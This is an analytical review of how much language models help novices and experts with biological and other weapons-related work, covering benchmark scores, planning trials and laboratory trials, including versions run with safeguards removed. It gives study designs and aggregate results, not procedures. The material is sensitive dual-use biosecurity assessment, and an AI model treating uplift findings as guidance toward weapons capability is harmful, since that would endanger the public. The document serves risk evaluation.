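The last column of the table counts questions that a model declined or only partly answered as correct, which gives an upper limit on what the model could do. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that could help with weapons, and Astra declined, or only partly answered, about a quarter of the 60 questions. The adjusted score rises whenever a model refuses more, even if the model is no more capable, and OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training. Leaving out the declined questions instead would give Astra about 86 per cent, which is still above the threshold, although those questions may have been harder than the rest.

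TroubleshootingBench was designed to test whether models can do more than repeat what they have read. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps substantially. They then introduced realistic mistakes and described the results. To score well, a model must apply what it learned elsewhere to a procedure it has not seen. However, only 12 experts took the test for comparison, so two or three people largely determine the 36.4 per cent threshold.

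ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses well-known published procedures with glaring errors added, yet it is the only one of the four on which Astra falls short of the threshold. This suggests that models don't always do best where the most has been published. The form of the question clearly matters. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78 per cent on the original multiple-choice version, compared with an average of 79 per cent for experts. Ho and Berg doubt that the underlying task is a good measure of risk, because the errors are artificial and a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

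OpenAI thinks models may be reaching the ceiling of both TroubleshootingBench and the 60-question test, and is considering retiring the tests. A model can outscore experts without reaching a test's ceiling. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described VCT as saturated because its model had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg criticised this description, as the best score was still below 44 per cent.

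### What the question already gives away

An expert who writes a troubleshooting question does much of the diagnosis for the model, by picking out the observations that matter and leaving out dozens that don't. A driver does the same for a mechanic by saying that the car stalls only on damp mornings, before the engine has warmed up. Someone who knows nothing about cars might say only that it keeps stalling, and might never have connected it with the weather. By asking the question, the expert also reveals that something has gone wrong, which a beginner may not realise until weeks later, if at all.

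SecureBio discusses a version of this objection, that even asking such detailed questions takes considerable expertise. It agrees that this is true "to some degree", but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems for which people then most need an expert. This answer is reasonable for failures that a beginner can see, but weaker for the kind that worries Olvera, in which someone spoils delicate material without noticing and so has no reason to ask.

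AISI's photograph questions partly address the objection, because a novice can send a picture without knowing which detail matters. But somebody still has to take the right picture at the right moment, and in the test an expert has already made sure of that. In a real conversation, a model can also ask for missing details or another photograph. A test with one question and one answer could therefore underestimate the help a patient user would get and overestimate the help a confused user would get.

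Wrong answers are another problem for beginners. Astra earned no credit on about 44 per cent of the VCT questions, partly because it refused some of them. A virologist might recognise a bad suggestion and ignore it, but a novice has little basis for telling it from a good one. The tests don't measure how much damage a model's mistakes do to someone who trusts it.

Ho and Berg add that typed questions cannot test somatic skill, and that existing evaluations barely cover access to a suitable laboratory. But they think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of somatic skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. They also argue that anyone who saw tacit knowledge in general as a major barrier should take high scores seriously, because much of it is not somatic. The scores are strong evidence against the belief that only an experienced colleague can give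 troubleshooting advice of this quality.

Sources disagree about how much more can be concluded from the scores. AI Frontiers treats VCT as "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability" that would serve a malicious user as well as a legitimate one. But the test involves no users, so it can't show how much of that ability they can draw on. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for assessments with clear control variables and realistic conditions, and VCT was not designed to provide either. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that doctoral researchers give. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who are leaders at SecureBio, call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question in *2025 in Review*.

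SecureBio found an early sign that capable models can go largely unused. After the virologists had taken VCT, it asked some of them whether a model that could match them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model in their work at the time.

Ho and Berg see low scores as more informative than high ones, because a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Even a low score is reassuring only if it reflects what the model can do, since refusals and poor prompting can also produce one. Leading models now outscore every expert on VCT, so the test can no longer provide that reassurance about them. It may still do so for smaller models, or for models whose developers have removed hazardous material from the training data. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has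 given several developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out. If a model trained on the filtered data scored poorly despite serious efforts to elicit its knowledge, that would be good evidence that the filtering had worked.

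## Novices with AI help on planning and computer tasks

RAND ran one of the first trials to measure how much a language model helps people plan a biological attack. According to Gupta and colleagues' review of earlier trials, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time.

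With only 15 teams, RAND could have missed a substantial effect. Even with an equal split, a trial that small can reliably detect only an effect about one and a half times the usual spread between teams. In early 2024, OpenAI ran a bigger trial, with 50 experts and 50 students, to test how much GPT-4 helped compared with the internet alone. It found at most a mild gain, which was no longer statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The models in both trials are now long out of date, and most later trials have found larger gains.

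### Novices answering specialist questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues, many of them at Scale AI and SecureBio, published the broadest of these later trials, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in February 2026. They used eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to a virology design exercise with a 13-hour limit. Participants with AI could compare answers from several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. The control group had ordinary web search, with Google's AI summaries turned off.

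The researchers in this study defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants, whom they classed as non-scientists, came from subjects including English, film and psychology. Over two months, these ten answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with the models and without them. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding or design task each, either with models or without. The number of participants was therefore small relative to the number of questions, and some participants had tested language models before.

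The main gain in accuracy discussed earlier, an odds ratio of 4.16, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On VCT, novices without the models averaged 5.1 per cent and those with them averaged 27.7 per cent. The scores were 10.4 and 41.3 per cent on a similar test about human pathogens, and 16.7 and 77.8 per cent on one of the coding tasks. Both groups scored zero on another coding task.

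These ratios are large partly because the control group scored so low. VCT leaves out questions that non-experts had answered with web search, so this group was bound to do badly. The gain of almost 23 percentage points is still real, but the ratio would probably be smaller on a test without that filter.

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not language models. However, they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so it's unclear how much of the novices' lead came from the models.

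The models gave no measurable advantage on the longest task, the virology design exercise. The control group averaged 58.2 per cent and the model group 53.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper behind the exercise, and they suspect that this removed the main way a model could have helped, finding the right source. That explanation is plausible, but only 15 people attempted the exercise, and the researchers accidentally omitted a required part from the instructions.

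The models made novices more confident, but the novices still judged their own answers poorly. When novices with models said they were 100 per cent sure, they scored about 45 per cent on average, compared with about 35 per cent for the control group. The models therefore narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure comes from a language model that labelled what participants wrote, and anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. At least some of the labels must be wrong, since the same labelling recorded refusals by a model for 22 per cent of participants in the control condition, who had no model.

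### Why models often did better alone

On most of the tests, a model working alone beat the novices who could consult it.

| Test | What it covers | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Problems in virology laboratories | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, on the full test) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Everyday laboratory methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
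| LAB-Bench | Research skills such as reading figures and finding literature | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

A novice who copied the best model's answer would have matched its score. Many didn't trust the models enough to do that, or didn't know which one to trust. About 83 per cent of participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and 52 per cent expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

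Checking a model's answers helps only if the person corrects more wrong answers than they spoil correct ones. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, and a novice changes a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrects one in 20 of its mistakes. The novice then scores 42.5 per cent, 7.5 points below the model. A specialist checking the same answers would probably correct more mistakes and spoil fewer correct answers.

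Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception, because novices with models beat even the best model. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model adds more when questions are open-ended. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for it early.

The participants' opinions of the models also don't fully explain the gains. They most often named explaining concepts as the most useful kind of help, followed by finding information, and only 12 per cent chose detecting errors. Yet people with AI corrected major errors much more often, according to a language model's labels of the written answers. The estimated difference was 37 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 to 67, so its size is very uncertain. If the difference is real, novices may be getting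 help with troubleshooting without recognising how much it matters.

Because novices perform worse than the models they use, a trial may understate what the same people could do after more practice with chatbots, or with an agent that carries out the task itself and depends less on their judgement. But the advice to defer more to the models comes from tests in which a wrong answer loses one mark, while trusting a wrong answer in a laboratory may waste weeks of work.

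### Writing a laboratory protocol

Most of the questions in that study had a known answer. AISI gave non-experts a more open task: writing a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If this is a 95 per cent interval from a simple comparison of two groups, AISI must have collected at least about 130 protocols from each.

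Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as models making it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert would succeed. That is true only if success was rare without a model. If 1 per cent of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds means about 4.5 per cent with a model, which is more than four times as high. If 10 per cent did, the figure with a model is 34 per cent, about three and a half times as high. If 40 per cent did, it is 76 per cent, less than double.

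AISI scores feasibility on a ten-point scale. A protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component, so it could not work as written. AISI describes this scale for protocols that models write on their own and other language models mark, and it presumably judged the novices' protocols in much the same way. It also had selected protocols tried in a laboratory to check the scores. This is better evidence than the scores alone, but it falls short of Transformer's claim that AISI tested the capability in a real laboratory. The 4.7 figure measures what novices wrote, and AISI didn't ask them to carry it out.

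Part of the result may reflect the model's ability more than the novice's. AISI found that models began writing feasible protocols by themselves in late 2024, and that they can do so in seconds, with the detail adjusted to the reader's level of knowledge. A novice could succeed at the writing task by asking for a protocol and handing it in. The trial still shows that people without training can get such a document out of a model, but not whether they understand it well enough to follow it.

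### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has asked people to plan a larger part of an attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The participants came from SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply people for AI projects. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

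In Gupta and colleagues' summary, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release, scored 1.70 times as high. These ratios compare marks, not the number of people with a workable plan. If marks ran from 0 to 100 per cent, the control group must have averaged below 40 per cent, because 2.53 times 40 is more than 100. With at most ten people in a group, one or two unusually good or bad plans could change either ratio noticeably.

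Anthropic had removed the safeguards, so refusals could not obscure the model's knowledge. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on the help the public version would give someone who asked openly.

By 2026 Anthropic's chemical and biological testing concentrated on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of that testing, explains that the company has this focus because it already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The focus makes sense for Anthropic's own decisions, but it leaves less public evidence about novices just as the models become more capable. The review urges Anthropic to run larger trials with human participants.

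Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two trials, one in which participants wrote a virology protocol and the other in which they wrote a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. The participants were biologists with doctoral-level training, so neither trial measured help to novices. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the card, virology protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the still older Opus 4.5.

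The fall from 6.6 to 4.3 critical failures is a clear improvement in the average protocol. But if any one critical failure would stop a protocol from working, an average of 4.3 is still far from success. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, the graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. The failure count was higher for Opus 4.6 than for its predecessor, which could mean that the newer model was worse at this task, or only that different people took part. This uncertainty suggests caution about small differences between models.

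### Writing a plan and improving one

Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, is much larger than the others, with 527 participants, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also separated two kinds of help that earlier trials had mostly combined. Gupta and colleagues call writing a plan from scratch with a model "generative uplift" and using one to improve an existing plan "revisionist uplift".

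Amazon divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups of between 35 and 49 people:

- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on the first day, then revised it with the model on the second.
- The control-only group wrote a plan without the model and did not return.
- The treatment-only group wrote a plan with the model from the start and did not return.

The researchers measured generative uplift by comparing the third group's plans with all plans written without the model on the first day. They measured revisionist uplift by comparing each crossover participant's second version with the first. The first day lasted six hours and the second lasted four. Participants without the model could use the internet through a traditional search engine.

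In the revision comparison, nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so any improvement includes the benefit of four extra hours and a fresh look. A second control group that revised with the internet alone would have shown how much of the improvement came from the model. The comparison between people who wrote their plans on the first day doesn't have this problem.

Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones came from people who had access to the model, after staff removed any remarks that would have revealed its use. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism, policing or military operations assessed each plan, and others joined in when the scores were far apart. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated its chance of success.

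Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if at least one score rose by a tenth of its range or more and the rise was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions had to hold for writing a plan and for improving one. The correction accounts for the number of scores compared by dividing the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each would have to pass a threshold of 0.25 per cent, which is strict enough to make a moderate gain easy to miss.

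| Type of weapon | Plans written with the model that experts rated as expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why an uplift study needs a control group. The share of model-assisted plans that experts rated expert-level was nearly the same in both fields, but only the radiological plans were materially better than those written without the model. Without a control group, the two fields would have seemed equally worrying. Amazon changed the model's training and filters before release and reported that the new version stayed below its thresholds.

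The two kinds of uplift sometimes differed. For at least one type of weapon, the model significantly improved scores in one comparison and significantly lowered them in the other. For chemical weapons, it helped people improve the non-scientific side of an existing plan more than the scientific side. In the radiological case, technical experts rated plans written with the model from the start as more likely to succeed than plans revised with it. One possible reason is that people who had already spent a day on a plan were reluctant to abandon its weak parts.

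Expert grading also has limits. For the biological plans written or revised with the model, technical specialists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7 per cent, while operational specialists put it at 25 per cent. Each group was judging partly outside its own field, and no experiment could settle which estimate was closer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the plans, so all these figures are informed guesses.

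### Why the trials disagree

The same amount of help could produce both a fivefold increase in the odds of a feasible protocol and a finding of "no material uplift" in biology. Suppose experts mark plans out of 10 and a model raises the average from 4 to 5, with about two-thirds of plans falling within one mark of the average both with and without the model. The average mark rises by 25 per cent, or a tenth of the scale. If a plan needs 5 to count as feasible, the pass rate rises from about 16 to 50 per cent, and the odds of passing rise just over fivefold. If only plans that score above 7 would work in practice, almost 98 per cent of people with the model would still fail.

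The measured benefit of a model also depends on what researchers give the control group. Amazon's participants received a scenario that had already settled several of an attacker's main decisions, a structured form to fill in, and a sample plan. These materials made the task easier without a model, and the study could not measure help with the decisions that the scenario had settled. By supplying the key paper for a virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues may have hidden a benefit in the same way. Filtering the VCT questions had the opposite effect.

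The models also differed in age, capability and how readily they answered. RAND tested systems from 2023, and Anthropic used a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues let people choose among commercial models that could still refuse. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were released together but had ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 in the same trial. The groups were too small to establish how much of that gap was due to the models. Progress in AI can't fully explain the differences between trials, because Amazon's, the most recently published of the novice trials, found one of the smallest effects in biology. Amazon doesn't name its model, so outsiders can't tell how that model compares with the ones Zhang and colleagues used.

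The trials also defined "novice" differently. For the chemical, biological and radiological plans, Amazon recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. It set no minimum for the nuclear plans. People with some training can search the internet more effectively, which raises the control group's score, but they can also ask a model better questions, so training could raise or lower the measured uplift. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the average gain in accuracy was 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant.

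Amazon excluded complete beginners because it thought they could not act on a model's guidance. That partly assumes an answer to the question uplift trials are meant to test. The assumption is reasonable for laboratory work, but the arts graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study gained a great deal on written questions. Amazon also excluded people with more training because it thought they could already plan an attack without a model. Some surely could, but others might need help with only one or two steps, and a model that provided it could make more difference to them than to any beginner.

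## Novices with AI help in the laboratory

Amazon assumes that complete beginners cannot act on a model's guidance. The only way to test this is to put them in a laboratory and see what they produce. Active Site, a research non-profit, did this on a large scale in the summer of 2025. Its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* briefly describes the trial, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, from February 2026, gives the full results.

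### The Active Site trial

The researchers recruited 153 novices from the Boston area, defining a novice as someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so many had some scientific background despite their limited laboratory experience.

Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and 76 to work without them. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and got GPT-5 when it came out in August. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous questions and answers. The control group could use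 search engines, videos and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them.

There were five tasks:

- pipetting, which served as a warm-up;
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing;
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA;
- virus production, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own;
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a particular genetic material a sample contains.

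Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as many times as they liked. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Together these imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

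Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together before anyone tested them.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. The laboratory was fully equipped, and the researchers supplied the starting materials for each task, so someone who failed at cloning could still attempt virus production. But participants had 156 hours in total, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask another person for technical help.

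### What the novices managed

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
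|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with the strongest evidence of a benefit in cell culture (P = 0.059). That P-value comes from a planned one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would give about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80 per cent against 63) and statistically significant on the one-sided test. But the people who dropped out may differ between the groups, which could bias this comparison despite the random assignment.

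Models also seem to have made cell culture quicker. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, compared with day 45 for the control group, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four.

The trial had little power to detect a difference in the main outcome because so few people finished. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

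The researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounts for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that access to AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed at a task without AI, this implies that about 28 per cent would succeed with it, with an interval from 15 to 52 per cent. The estimated probability that AI gives any benefit is 85.5 per cent.

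The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though fewer people in the AI group completed it, because the model draws on results from the tasks where that group did better. This is a sensible way to use sparse data, but the researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, and five tasks are a small basis for generalising about laboratory work. The estimate is better evidence that the benefit of AI is not very large than that there is a modest benefit.

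The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and each step except the last one in cloning was completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps in its shorter account.) These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, because everyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A further analysis avoids that problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It puts the probability that models helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

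### Which skills were hard to learn

The trial also shows how far novices get in a few weeks with no teacher, whether or not they have AI. Half of the control group passed a strict pipetting test within about three days, and half of the AI group passed within two. Those who passed typically needed eight attempts without AI and five with it. Pipetting had seemed harder at first, and on the second day the researchers added a lower standard so that struggling participants could move on.

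Cell culture is a better test, because students usually learn to keep cells free of contamination and to recognise healthy ones by working beside someone experienced. Even so, 55 per cent of the control group succeeded using only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes this as much higher than anticipated, although the researchers had used almost the same figure, 53 per cent, when planning the size of the trial. Their estimates for the other two core tasks were much less accurate. They had expected 58.5 per cent of the control group to succeed at cloning and 42 per cent at virus production, but only 18 and 12 per cent did.

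These results support SecureBio's claim that people can learn basic hand skills in days or weeks, at least in a well-equipped laboratory and to the standard these tasks required. They fit less well with the idea that a lack of somatic tacit knowledge stops most novices at the start. But the low success rates on the harder tasks don't show which kind of know-how was missing, since a person can fail at cloning by being clumsy or by choosing the wrong materials.

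Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had almost twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Small differences in previous laboratory experience had no measurable effect. Reasoning scores predicted success about as strongly in the AI group as in the control group, so there is no sign that models helped lower-scoring participants catch up, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

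### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 30 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
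|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters predicted the control group's results fairly closely, but every group of forecasters had a median forecast for the AI group that was too high. Virologists overestimated the novices most, although they expected a smaller relative boost from the models than the superforecasters did. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard these tasks were to learn. With only 17 virologists, however, the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

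The trial had too little statistical power to distinguish a small benefit from none, but it was large enough to show that the forecast success rate of 27 per cent was much too high for novices using the models of mid-2025. The 95 per cent interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2 to 13 per cent.

The results changed forecasters' opinions about risk only slightly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

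The forecasters then predicted how the AI group would do if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median forecast was 7 per cent in 2026, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts are cautious and depend on why the models helped so little in 2025.

### Why the models helped so little

The participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with chatbots than with any single website. Yet when asked at the end which resources had been most helpful, both groups put YouTube first, ahead of every individual model. A video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how an experienced person handles equipment, and a written description may not be enough for someone who has never seen these things. People can misjudge what helped them, though, as the novices in the written tests seem to have done when they underrated error correction.

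Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people in the AI group came to think the models had helped them less, while people in the control group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard work.

Use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Heavier users were not reliably more successful at cell culture. The estimated odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because a conscientious person may ask more questions and also work more carefully, while someone whose cells keep dying has more to ask about.

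Many participants may also have used the models badly. About 40 per cent apparently never uploaded a photograph, although the best models could by then interpret pictures of laboratory problems. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not those sent to Claude. Participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

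The most damaging problem was that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This did the most harm in cloning, where participants had to analyse DNA sequences and choose compatible materials. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the control group, but was no more likely to order the right ones. Someone who trusted wrong advice might not discover the mistake until the experiment failed, and even then might blame poor technique.

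### Where the cloning attempts failed

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before doing any cloning at the bench, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, and the analysis concentrated on this choice. It requires no manual skill and can be made entirely on a computer, so a good model should be able to help.

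According to the trial's original records, choosing materials caused hardly any trouble. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 completed the task. It looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used a wrong combination in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore classified people by what they used in their last attempt.

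| Stage reached | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to work with models | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Bad choices, rather than a lack of hand skill, account for much of the failure among novices who got as far as ordering materials. Of these 60 novices, 12 (20 per cent) succeeded, but 31 finished with a plan that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41 per cent succeeded.

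The 41 per cent figure may overstate the share of all the novices who had the necessary skill, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful or more able. The 31 others might have done worse at the bench with the same plan.

Classifying people by their last attempt may also inflate the figure. Someone who started with the right pieces, failed because of poor technique and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having made a bad choice, so the calculation would leave out their earlier failure while including everyone who succeeded. The success rate is also uncertain because there were only 29 people, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 26 to 59 per cent. On the other hand, some of the 17 who failed with a workable plan may have run out of time.

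By a rough calculation, if better advice had led the other 31 people to use a workable plan and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate would then have been 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the control group, a risk ratio of nearly 1.8. If the 31 had succeeded only half as often, the ratio would have been about 1.3. Either ratio would favour the AI group, whereas the actual result slightly favoured the control group. Both estimates assume that the models would have advised everyone correctly and that everyone would have followed the advice.

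The analysis also weakens one piece of evidence that the models helped. The AI group led on 21 steps, including requesting the correct materials, but the trial credited people who ordered the right pieces even if they also ordered wrong ones. The group's lead on that step may reflect larger orders as well as better understanding.

AISI found a similar weakness when it tested models without novices. By late 2025, models could find the genetic sequences needed for this kind of design in online databases, even from vague instructions, but they still struggled to finish a design. For example, they put sequences in the wrong order. The way a few beginners phrased their questions therefore does not fully explain the wrong advice on this part of the task.

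Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and cope better with poorly written prompts. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but no new group of novices used the 2026 models in a laboratory to test it. A model that avoids the earlier mistakes may still make a different one later, when a novice in the laboratory describes a failure badly.

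SecureBio had a position in this debate. Jia and colleagues had published SecureBio's case against relying on inexperience nine days earlier, and one researcher, Nelly Mak, worked on both pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose a step on which they expected models to be useful. The finding about this step is still strong because their counts come from notebooks written during the trial, but it is much weaker evidence about cell culture or virus production, where more of the work is done by hand.

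### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task was to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein over three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

Three of the five participants with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Everyone who failed could try again, and the researchers report final totals of four out of five with the model and three out of five without it. The total of three doesn't match their own description, in which only two participants without the model succeeded, one at the first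 attempt and one at the second.

The final totals would be a poor measure of uplift even without that discrepancy, because experts helped people who were stuck. For example, they offered to help someone write another prompt and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This made sense in a pilot meant to find out where people got stuck, but it means neither group's results show what novices can do alone.

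The researchers' observations are more useful than the totals. Five of the six first-attempt failures came on the second day, so one part of the procedure was evidently much harder than the rest. In early sessions, volunteers had tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, but they found it distracting and mostly went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid that mistake, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

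The researchers recommend dividing a procedure into separate parts and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. They also suggest adding difficulties, such as mislabelled samples or missing supplies, to see whether a model helps people diagnose a problem. These changes would bring a trial closer to measuring troubleshooting.

AISI reached a more positive conclusion from its own laboratory studies, reporting in December 2025 that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. However, AISI gives no sample sizes or success rates and does not say how a control group performed. That comparison matters because more than half of Active Site's control group managed cell culture without a model.

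AISI's finding about heavier use and the Active Site trial's finding could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The tasks and models may have differed, and Active Site's estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit from heavier use. Neither finding shows that heavier use causes success, because participants chose how much to use the models. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning some of the AI group to much more training and practice.

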